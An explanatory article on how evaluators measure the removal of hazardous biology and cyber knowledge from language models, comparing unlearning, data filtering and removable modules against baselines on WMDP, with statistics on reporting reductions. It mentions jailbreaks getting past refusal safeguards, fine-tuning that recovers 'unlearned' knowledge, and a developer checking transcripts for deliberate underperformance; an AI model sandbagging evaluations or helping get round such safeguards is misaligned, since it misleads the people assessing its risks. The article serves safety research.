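# Measuring the removal of hazardous capabilities against an unmodified baseline model

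## What is compared, and why

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which is relevant to making biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Developers try to remove this knowledge from a model or block access to it. To measure how well an intervention works, evaluators give the same test to the modified model and to a baseline model, which is the same model without the intervention. The difference between the two scores is the measured suppression.

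*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and influential comparison of this kind. It introduced WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing such knowledge from a trained model. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 63.7% of the biology questions correctly before RMU and 31.2% after it. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Later that year, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) reported that further training could restore at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested, including RMU. This suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

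Li and colleagues also applied RMU to two larger models. Their scores, in percent with the baseline first, were:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target of RMU) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
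| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It served here as a control, a test of harmless knowledge that the intervention should leave unchanged.

Li and colleagues call the hazardous-knowledge scores of Zephyr and Yi near random, but a score of 31.2% on the 1,273 biology questions is still clearly above chance. Guessing would give a score between about 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. Some hazardous knowledge may have survived, or the wording or options of some questions may give away the answer.

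RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes on to the next. It retrains the model on hazardous and harmless text together, so as to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{hazardous}} \, \| M(x) - c\,u \|^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmless}} \, \| M(x) - M_0(x) \|^2$$

Here $M(x)$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model under modification, and $M_0(x)$ for those of the frozen baseline. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random direction $u$, with $c$ setting their size. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the inflated activations. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes any drift from the baseline on harmless text. For biology, the hazardous text consisted of research papers, including those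 from which experts had written WMDP questions, but RMU never trained on the questions themselves. Because only three layers change, Li and colleagues remark that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a method that redirects activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. It reports that Zephyr's accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47% on cybersecurity questions and from 58.90% to 58.05% on MMLU. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy as better preservation of the model's other capabilities.

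### The WMDP questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Writing the questions cost more than $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the Center for AI Safety's summary of that release, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a forerunner of RMU called CUT.

A public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach someone that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore used proxy questions, which cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge but that experts judged safe to publish. A proxy can be a precursor, neighbor, or component of the hazardous knowledge. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker needs several parts to make a working weapon, and a question can cover one part without describing the whole. The biology questions range from the history of bioweapons programs to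 research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses used as carriers in gene therapy.

Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know, based on threat models that describe the steps an attacker would have to take. At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of each question, and the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists reviewed every question in biology and chemistry, the areas of most concern. Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive biology questions out of the public set and used them privately to test whether the public questions were a reasonable proxy for sensitive ones.

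This approach assumes that a model without the neighboring knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks what an attacker would need. They don't take a high score to mean that a model could help an attacker, because it may still be unable to combine its facts into the steps of a plan.

### Four kinds of intervention

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. They often add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that these protections do not change the knowledge stored in the model. A user may therefore still reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards.

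Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. RMU is one method. Another, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that each adjustment makes the hazardous text less predictable to the model. Because unlearning starts from a finished model, a company can apply it just before release without paying for a new training run. Li and colleagues also hoped it would protect against jailbreaks, since a jailbreak can't extract hazardous knowledge if unlearning has really removed it.

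In data filtering, developers remove documents on a hazardous topic before they train the model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a keyword list from 24,453 documents collected for WMDP as hazardous biology text. Their filter sent any training document with two or more of the listed terms to a classifier for review or, in the strictest version, removed it immediately. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same quantity, 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered are called paired models.

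Removable modules confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that developers can later switch off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model and train the whole model on labeled text. The core network and the virology module process each batch of virology papers together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability that the researchers set. Most virology-specific knowledge should therefore end up in the module, and deleting the module should delete the capability. One training run with four modules gives sixteen configurations, so a vetted laboratory could use the model with the virology module on while the public uses it with the module off. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, has not applied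 the method to any production model.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another version of this idea, in which hazardous text can update only a designated set of weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar rule to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Hazardous text can update only the router and certain target experts. The other experts meanwhile train on general text with the target experts switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge already in those other experts decays.

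### Why evaluators report a difference

Suppose a model scores 28% on WMDP biology after one of these interventions. The intervention may have worked very well, but the model could also have the same score if it was too small to learn the material or its training text never covered it, leaving the intervention nothing to remove.

What the evaluator wants to know is how the modified model would have scored if nobody had intervened. Nobody can observe that, so the baseline model stands in for it, much as the untreated group does in a medical trial:

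$$\text{measured suppression} = S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{modified}}$$

For Zephyr on biology, the difference is 63.7 − 31.2 = 32.5 percentage points. If the two versions differ only in the intervention and are tested under the same conditions, the intervention caused the difference. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that other researchers could study the causal impact of removing part of the training data.

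The baseline must also score far enough above chance for a loss of capability to be measurable. RMU lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only 15.8 points, about half the fall in biology, but Zephyr had started just 19 points above chance in cybersecurity. The raw difference therefore doesn't show that RMU worked half as well there. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until they reached about 50% on WMDP biology, roughly 25 points above chance, so that filtering had a measurable capability to remove.

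A difference in scores can count as the effect of the intervention only if evaluators get five things right: the baseline, the questions, the scoring rule, the control tests, and the effort they put into drawing out the capability.

For unlearning, the natural baseline is the same model before the procedure. Filtering leaves no earlier version to compare against, so someone has to train a second model without the filter. Roland and colleagues compare their modular network with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They report a "compute ratio", which is the fraction of the baseline's training it took for the baseline to predict a given kind of text equally well. In a trial on children's stories, the modular network scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, meaning that it predicted those stories about as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through training. A separate model that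 never saw the topic scored 0.65. The same baseline can also score differently in different laboratories. Li and colleagues give Zephyr's starting score on the cybersecurity questions as 44.0%, while *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* gives 43.10%. A difference of about one point hardly matters when the score falls by sixteen, but it could hide a small effect, which is a good reason to test both versions with the same software on the same day.

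The questions have to test the knowledge the intervention was meant to remove. Researchers often unlearn from the collections of hazardous text that accompany WMDP and expect the score to drop to 25%. *SHRED* (2026) roughly checked that expectation by searching the accompanying text for long keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were accidental. A model could therefore lose everything in the collection and still answer many of the questions from knowledge it had picked up elsewhere. The measured suppression would then look disappointing for reasons largely unrelated to the unlearning method.

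Li and colleagues compared the values that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the highest as its choice. The models did not have to write an answer, so they could not refuse. The unmodified Yi-34B declined to help when asked a reworded biology question directly, but it scored 75.3% on the multiple-choice questions. Refusal training could therefore greatly change the responses users see while barely changing a WMDP score.

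Control tests check whether a method got a low score by damaging the whole model. Li and colleagues tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr for comparison. One of them, SCRUB, lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 43.8%, but it also lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 51.2% and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU left MT-Bench at 7.10. Zephyr's chemistry score also suggests that RMU did not cause general damage, which should have lowered that score along with the others even though RMU did not target chemistry. But an average over many subjects can hide damage to one of them. Zephyr lost one point on MMLU as a whole and 26.5 points on MMLU's virology questions, which put introductory virology at about chance. RMU had removed a good deal of ordinary textbook knowledge along with its target.

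A model may be capable of more than it shows when asked plainly, and an intervention can widen that gap. Evaluators therefore try to draw the capability out, and the comparison is fair only if they try equally hard with the modified model and the baseline. Roland and colleagues briefly train each model on the same fixed sample of text about the removed subject, 512 passages in their more realistic experiments, and then measure it again. They describe this as simulating an attacker with limited means. They expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power would partly recover the capability, even from models whose developers had filtered the subject out of the data before training.

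## Choosing the baseline model

How closely a baseline can match the modified model depends largely on when the developer intervened. Unlearning starts from a finished model, which can serve as the baseline, while filtering the training data requires a second training run on unfiltered data to produce one. Companies that test their largest models often use whatever other version they already have.

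| Baseline | What the difference measures | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before unlearning | The unlearning procedure | General damage to the model |
| A paired model trained on unfiltered data | Filtering | The text that fills the gap; luck in each training run |
| The same network with a knowledge module on | What the module contributes | Damage to the rest of the network when the module goes |
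| A "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse | Refusal | Any other difference in that stage of training |
| The previous release | Everything that changed between releases | Size, data, training methods, safeguards |

Unlearning allows the cleanest comparison. In the RMU experiment, the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B came from the same initial training run, so random variation in that run affected both scores alike, and the baseline required no extra training. The main remaining concern is that unlearning damaged the model as a whole, which control tests can detect.

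### Paired models

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text. The final phase used 50 billion tokens, half of them from new web pages and the rest mostly from academic papers, instruction-following examples, and Wikipedia. They included a lot of scientific text in the final phase to raise the baseline's WMDP score.

The keyword list contained 6,178 terms. The strong filter, which relied on the list alone, removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents in the main phase (8.42%) and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter, which added the classifier's review, removed 4.96% in the final phase.

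To keep every model's training equally long, O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text and, when they used the weak filter in the final phase, replaced the removed documents with others that the term list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text roughly constant, but it also means that the difference between the two scores has several parts:

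$$S_{\text{baseline}} - S_{\text{modified}} = R - F + (\varepsilon_{\text{baseline}} - \varepsilon_{\text{modified}})$$

Here $R$ is the number of points the removed text adds to the baseline's score, and $F$ is the number the filler text adds to the modified model's score. Each $\varepsilon$ is random variation from training. Two models trained on identical data will still score a little differently, because training starts from random weights and takes documents in a random order.

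The cleared documents could well teach some biology that helps with WMDP questions. In that case $F$ is positive, and the difference understates what the removed text contributed. Repeated web pages probably teach little biology, but filler of any kind can affect the control tests. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that, in an experiment on Wikipedia, models trained for the same number of steps without the biology articles predicted articles on other subjects better than the unfiltered model did. They had spent more of their training on those subjects.

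$R$ also covers more than hazardous knowledge, because the strong filter removes a good deal of harmless biology too. When O'Brien and colleagues tried the term list on a labeled collection that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the knowledge they wanted to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues list one trained model for each combination of filters. Training a single model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The error bars in their charts come from repeating attacks on the finished models three or four times, so they don't measure how much the scores would change by chance if someone trained the models again.

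The full set of filtered models provides some indirect evidence. The scores below are percentages on 868 WMDP biology questions, chosen to be hard to guess, and on LAMBADA, a control test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Filter, main phase | Filter, final phase | WMDP biology subset | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 47.08 |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37 | 47.29 |
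| Strong | Weak | 33.99 | 54.05 |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25 | 51.81 |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75 | 48.86 |

All four filtered models score 6.2 to 9.0 points below the baseline on biology and differ from one another by at most 2.8 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But it could easily explain the ranking of the filters. The model with the strong filter in both phases scored 1.4 points (12 questions) higher than the one with the weak filter in the final phase. On LAMBADA, which has nothing to do with biology, one filtered model beat the baseline by seven points because of the filler, luck or both.

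The four comparisons are also not fully independent, because they share one baseline. If that model scored high by chance, all four differences are too large. O'Brien and colleagues released one checkpoint from the main phase for each filter, which suggests that the four filtered models came from two main training runs, each finished in two ways.

Even one trained model can have several scores. O'Brien and colleagues report baseline scores of 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% on the same subset of questions across their tables. The model with the strong filter throughout scores 35.37% in one table and 34.68% in another, so its measured suppression is 7.6 or 8.5 points, depending on the table.

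They did rule out lack of practice with multiple-choice questions as the reason the filtered model scored lower. The filter might have removed exam-style documents along with the hazardous ones, so they further trained the baseline and a weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the term list. The baseline gained 2.07 points and the filtered model 1.96, so the gap between them barely changed.

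Some developers filter a model's training data but don't train a second version on the unfiltered data for comparison. This was the case for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

### Switching a module on and off

A removable module avoids the second run, because the same network can serve as both baseline and modified model. Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Every layer of a standard language model contains a block of artificial neurons that transforms the activations passing through it. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places a much narrower block beside it for each sensitive subject. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core block had 6,400 neurons per layer and each of the four modules had 640. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

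$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ stands for the activations that enter the blocks, $E_i$ for the module on subject $i$, and $m_i$ for its switch.

For each batch of training text, the model predicts the text, and the training software then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the 800-million-parameter model, the software adjusted the virology module's weights on every batch of virology papers and the core's weights on about half of them. On general batches, it usually ran and trained the core alone. In a fifth of these batches, it also ran and trained a randomly chosen module, so that the core would learn to work with or without modules.

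The four switches, which the developer sets after training, account for the $2^4 = 16$ configurations.

Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, adds no new blocks. It reserves a small part of an ordinary network for the sensitive subject. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the reserved part of each layer consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which are the components that carry information between words. Training then depended on the label of each article:

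1. For a biology article, the whole network made the prediction, but the software set the adjustments to all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learned.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the software switched the reserved weights off during prediction, so the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
3. For the remaining articles, training went on as usual and could adjust any weight.

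At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. GRAM lets the core learn from some of the labeled hazardous text, whereas this method lets it learn only from hazardous text that the labels missed.

With either method, an evaluator can compare the model with the hazardous part on and off. Both versions come from one training run, so chance differences between training runs can't explain a gap between them, though other factors can. Roland and colleagues varied GRAM's settings on the children's stories and scored the results with their compute ratio. This measures how far through its training the baseline was when it predicted a text as well as the model being scored, so the baseline itself scores 1.

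When a random module was active on every general batch, the core came to depend on having one, and its score on general stories fell to 0.79 with all modules off. A large on/off difference in such a model can therefore come from damage as well as lost knowledge. When the core learned from every batch on the sensitive topics, the model still scored 0.89 on those topics with their modules off. The core had learned most of what the modules were supposed to hold, which can make the on/off difference small.

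For this reason Roland and colleagues used outside references as well. Besides the baseline, they trained filtered models from scratch, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one sensitive topic. On the stories, the average compute ratios over these five combinations were:

| Model | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
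| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the removed subject. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, and they were again with an 800-million-parameter model. The sensitive subjects for that model were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

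Only five of the sixteen configurations had a matching filtered model. Roland and colleagues also switched on all four modules together and found that the model performed as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. This is encouraging because the model had never been trained with all four on.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind the baseline. But each size has its own baseline, and the baselines improve with size. They point out that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They trained three models per condition at the smaller sizes, but only one per condition at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

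In these experiments, a baseline's scores could depend on how its training batches were composed. Software usually processes a large batch in small pieces and adds up the adjustments. Roland and colleagues trained two ordinary 200-million-parameter models on all the data. For one, each large batch mixed general and sensitive text, and for the other, all the pieces of a batch were of the same kind. The second model scored only 0.76 on the sensitive text it was meant to retain, against 1.00 for the first, although nobody had tried to suppress anything. In the main scaling experiment, the baselines used mixed batches at every size, while the other models used them only at 5 billion parameters. This difference probably had little effect on scores for removed subjects, since GRAM scored 0.70 on them with uniform batches and 0.69 with mixed ones, but it makes scores for retained subjects harder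 to trust.

All of these scores measure next-word prediction, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of the work. Much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. Nobody can convert a compute ratio of 0.77 into a number of correct answers on WMDP, let alone into a measure of how much a model could help someone in a laboratory.

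### How far the score should fall

The filtered models in the GRAM experiments, which never saw the removed data, also show how far a score should fall, which can't be learned from a baseline alone. By Roland and colleagues' definition, an ideal method would bring the compute ratio on a removed subject down to 0. Yet the filtered models still scored 0.78 on the removed stories, because children's stories have so much in common.

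On the stories, complete removal means a drop of 0.22, from 1.00 to 0.78. MaxEnt's drop of 0.16 is about 73% of that. GRAM's drop of 0.23 slightly exceeds 0.22, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The same reasoning applies to WMDP, where researchers often aim for the chance score of 25%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on little of the hazardous text but still scored 34% to 37% on the 868 questions. General biology, leftover clues in the options, and hazardous text that got past the filter could account for some of that. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, and it brought the multiple-choice score below that of the filtered models.

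If a model does worse than one that hardly saw the hazardous material, the removal method has probably also blocked answers that the model could have worked out from general knowledge. Circuit breaking's lower score therefore doesn't show that it removed more knowledge than filtering did. Nobody has trained a Zephyr without the hazardous text, so there is no way to tell whether its score of 31.2% after RMU is too high or too low.

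A filtered model is a good reference only if the filter worked. Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding the labels on half of their training data. Filtering treated the unlabeled half as general text, so the filtered model learned from the hazardous documents in it and scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM switched on every module for unlabeled text, and the hazardous knowledge seems to have collected in the modules that already specialized in it. Anyone who assumed the filtered model had never seen the hazardous data would have set the target much too high.

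*Beyond Data Filtering* avoids this problem by using children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The language of every story was known, so the paper could use a reference model trained on no Spanish stories. Selective gradient masking came close to this reference model even when 1% of the Spanish text had no label. A model that has lost its reserved weights may give all Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its error and makes it seem to know less Spanish than it does, so the paper recalibrates the probabilities before comparing models.

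They then trained a series of reference models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish, without the recalibration, so that they could express any remaining knowledge as an equivalent amount of text. One masked model had trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After they removed its reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the network. A series of reference models is more informative than a single one, but it takes many training runs and has so far worked only on very small models.

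On Wikipedia the labels were less reliable, and there was no perfect reference. The researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another that also went without medicine, chemistry and the environment. Averaged over three runs, the masked model predicted biology worse than either of them. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of biology left in articles with other labels. General damage to the masked model is unlikely to be the main reason. It was slightly worse on other subjects, as if it had had about 5% less training, but it still did worse on biology when the researchers compared models at equal performance on general text. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

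### Helpful-only versions and earlier releases

Training a second frontier model just as a baseline would be extremely expensive. Companies mostly use other comparisons in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe the tests they ran.

A helpful-only version of a model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows why evaluators want one. In a test of political influence campaigns, the released model refused to take part, so the test could not show whether it was able to run such a campaign. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it still fell well short of running one on its own.

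Comparing a helpful-only version with the released model isolates the effect of refusals. It can't show whether filtering or unlearning worked, because both versions normally contain the same knowledge. To measure the effect of filtering or unlearning in a chatbot, evaluators need helpful-only versions of both the modified model and the baseline. If both models refuse, they may score equally badly however much knowledge the modified one lacks. If only the modified model refuses, its refusals will look like missing knowledge.

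Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes a similar pair. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. If Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 in biology, the difference would measure how well the safeguards block such work.

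Anthropic bases its stated conclusions about biological risk on comparisons between releases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that, for chemical and biological weapons, the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic on the four versions of Opus 4.6 used in its dangerous-capability tests: two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from these tests to look for refusals and deliberate underperformance. Testing several versions makes it less likely that refusals hide a capability, but none of the four is a baseline for measuring the removal of knowledge.

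OpenAI also compares new models with earlier releases. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on the company's test of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. This is a security test, so it doesn't establish which baseline OpenAI uses in biology.

Comparing a model with an earlier release or a rival's model helps show whether it adds to existing risk, but it is a poor way to measure an intervention. Thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offense and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. But Opus 5 also costs half as much as Fable 5 and is probably a smaller model. If it scored lower than Fable 5 on a biology test, the cause could be the omitted training, the model's size, or any other difference between the two. Separating these causes would require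 a second Opus 5, trained in the same way but with the omitted material included.

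## Calculating the reduction

Even with a suitable baseline, the formula an evaluator uses to compare the two models' scores can make the same reduction look small or large. For example, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's performance on hazardous questions by 33%. It would be equally correct to report a reduction of 2.9 percentage points, since the model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

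### Anthropic's filtering study

In this study, Anthropic tested whether filtering could remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every training document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold before training a model from scratch.

They tried six kinds of classifier. One of those that used the least compute measured how densely names from a list of hazardous entities appeared in a document. Another, which used much more compute, prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the document broke a set of written rules. A third compared the predictions of an ordinary model and a model specialized in hazardous text, and flagged documents that the specialized model predicted much better.

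To get documents with known labels for comparing the classifiers, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless MMLU questions and hazardous WMDP questions. They scored each classifier by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with missed documents and false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules scored 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole training set. A small model fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94, and they chose it for the full scan.

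The F1 scores did not reliably predict how well a filter would work. When the researchers added the Sonnet classifier as a second step, the filtered model did slightly better on hazardous questions than the baseline. They suspect this is because real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help either, so they used the small classifier alone.

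Each comparison paired a filtered model with a baseline. The researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents. New text therefore replaced the removed documents, and the filtered model could learn something from it that was not in the baseline's training data. O'Brien and colleagues had mostly repeated text instead.

The hazardous questions came from WMDP. The control tests covered prose, code, math, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which an overly aggressive filter would probably hurt most. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the researchers found no significant drop on any control test. Math was the only control with unclear results, because filtering hurt it at some of the thresholds they tried and helped at others.

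A result picked from those at a range of thresholds may be partly due to luck. Training a second pair of models at the same threshold would show how much.

### Three ways to express the drop

Let $B$ be the baseline's score, $M$ the modified model's score and $c$ the chance level. The three common measures are:

$$\text{absolute drop} = B - M$$

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{B - M}{B}$$

$$\text{chance-corrected reduction} = 1 - \frac{M - c}{B - c}$$

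In Anthropic's study, the baseline model scored 33.7% and the filtered model scored 30.8%, an absolute drop of 2.9 points. Dividing by 33.7 gives a relative drop of 8.6%. Chance is 25%, so the baseline was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it. The chance-corrected reduction is 1 − 5.8/8.7, or 33%.

The relative drop is hard to interpret because it can't reach 100% unless the model does worse than guessing. If filtering had removed everything the test could detect, the score would have fallen to 25%, which is a relative drop of only 26% but a chance-corrected reduction of 100%.

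The choice also affects comparisons between subjects. RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score by about twice as many points as its cybersecurity score, but it removed almost the same share of the score above chance:

| Comparison | Scores (%) | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | 33.7 → 30.8 | 2.9 | 9% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 42.97 → 35.37 | 7.6 | 18% | 42% |
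| RMU on Zephyr, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 32.5 | 51% | 84% |
| RMU on Zephyr, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 15.8 | 36% | 83% |

The table can't show which filter was better, because the two filtering studies used different models and different selections of questions.

The chance-corrected reduction has a simple meaning if a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers then scores

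$$S = k + (1 - k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{S - c}{1 - c}$$

By this formula, Anthropic's baseline answered 8.7/75 = 11.6% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the filtered model 5.8/75 = 7.7%. Filtering reduced this share by a third, which matches the chance-corrected reduction because the factor $1 - c$ cancels out. In absolute terms, the drop is only 3.9 percentage points because the baseline's share was already low.

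A real model can fall between knowing an answer and guessing at random. If it can rule out two of the four options, it will get about half of those questions right without knowing any of the answers. The drop in score from a given loss of knowledge also depends on how hard the questions are.

The correction is sensitive to the assumed chance level, especially when the baseline scores close to it. Suppose a model with no hazardous knowledge could score 28% by using clues in the wording. Substituting 28 for 25 raises the reduction in Anthropic's study from 33% to 51%. With chance at 25%, a one-point drop from a baseline of 27% would count as a 50% reduction.

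Some researchers measure the reduction without using accuracy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. It estimates how much more computing power a model trained on the filtered data would need to predict medical text as well as the baseline does. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, the estimate is 7,000 times as much. This measure has no chance level to correct for and suits small models that would barely beat guessing on WMDP. But like Roland and colleagues' compute ratio, it can't be converted into a share of knowledge lost, and a factor of 7,000 may correspond to a modest difference in how well the two models predict text.

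### How certain is the 33%?

Chen and colleagues report both accuracies with ±0.4 points but don't say what it represents. If it is a standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the absolute drop has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.57$ points and a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.0 points.

The chance-corrected reduction is less certain because the baseline's error affects both the drop and the number it is divided by. The standard approximation for a ratio gives

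$$SE \approx \frac{1}{B - c}\sqrt{SE_M^2 + \left(\frac{M - c}{B - c}\right)^2 SE_B^2} = \frac{1}{8.7}\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.667^2 \times 0.4^2} \approx 0.055$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 22% to 44%. If the ±0.4 is already a 95% interval, the range narrows to about 28% to 39%.

Either range may be too narrow. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Data noise arises because the test is only a sample of the possible questions, and a different sample would give a different score. Data noise matters here because the evaluator wants to know about hazardous knowledge in general, not about one set of questions.

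*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score $S$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong as $\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. At a score of 33.7%, a standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions, and WMDP has only 3,668. The ±0.4 therefore probably leaves out most of the data noise. It may describe how much the score varied when the researchers repeated the test.

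WMDP has 1,681 biology and chemistry questions. If the test used each question once, the standard error would be more than a point for each score and 1.6 points for the difference between two independent scores. A drop of 2.9 points would then have a 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 6.1, which includes zero.

Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

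### Comparing the models question by question

Both models normally answer the same questions, so their scores aren't independent. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes. Comparing the averages as if each model had answered a separate set of questions therefore overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

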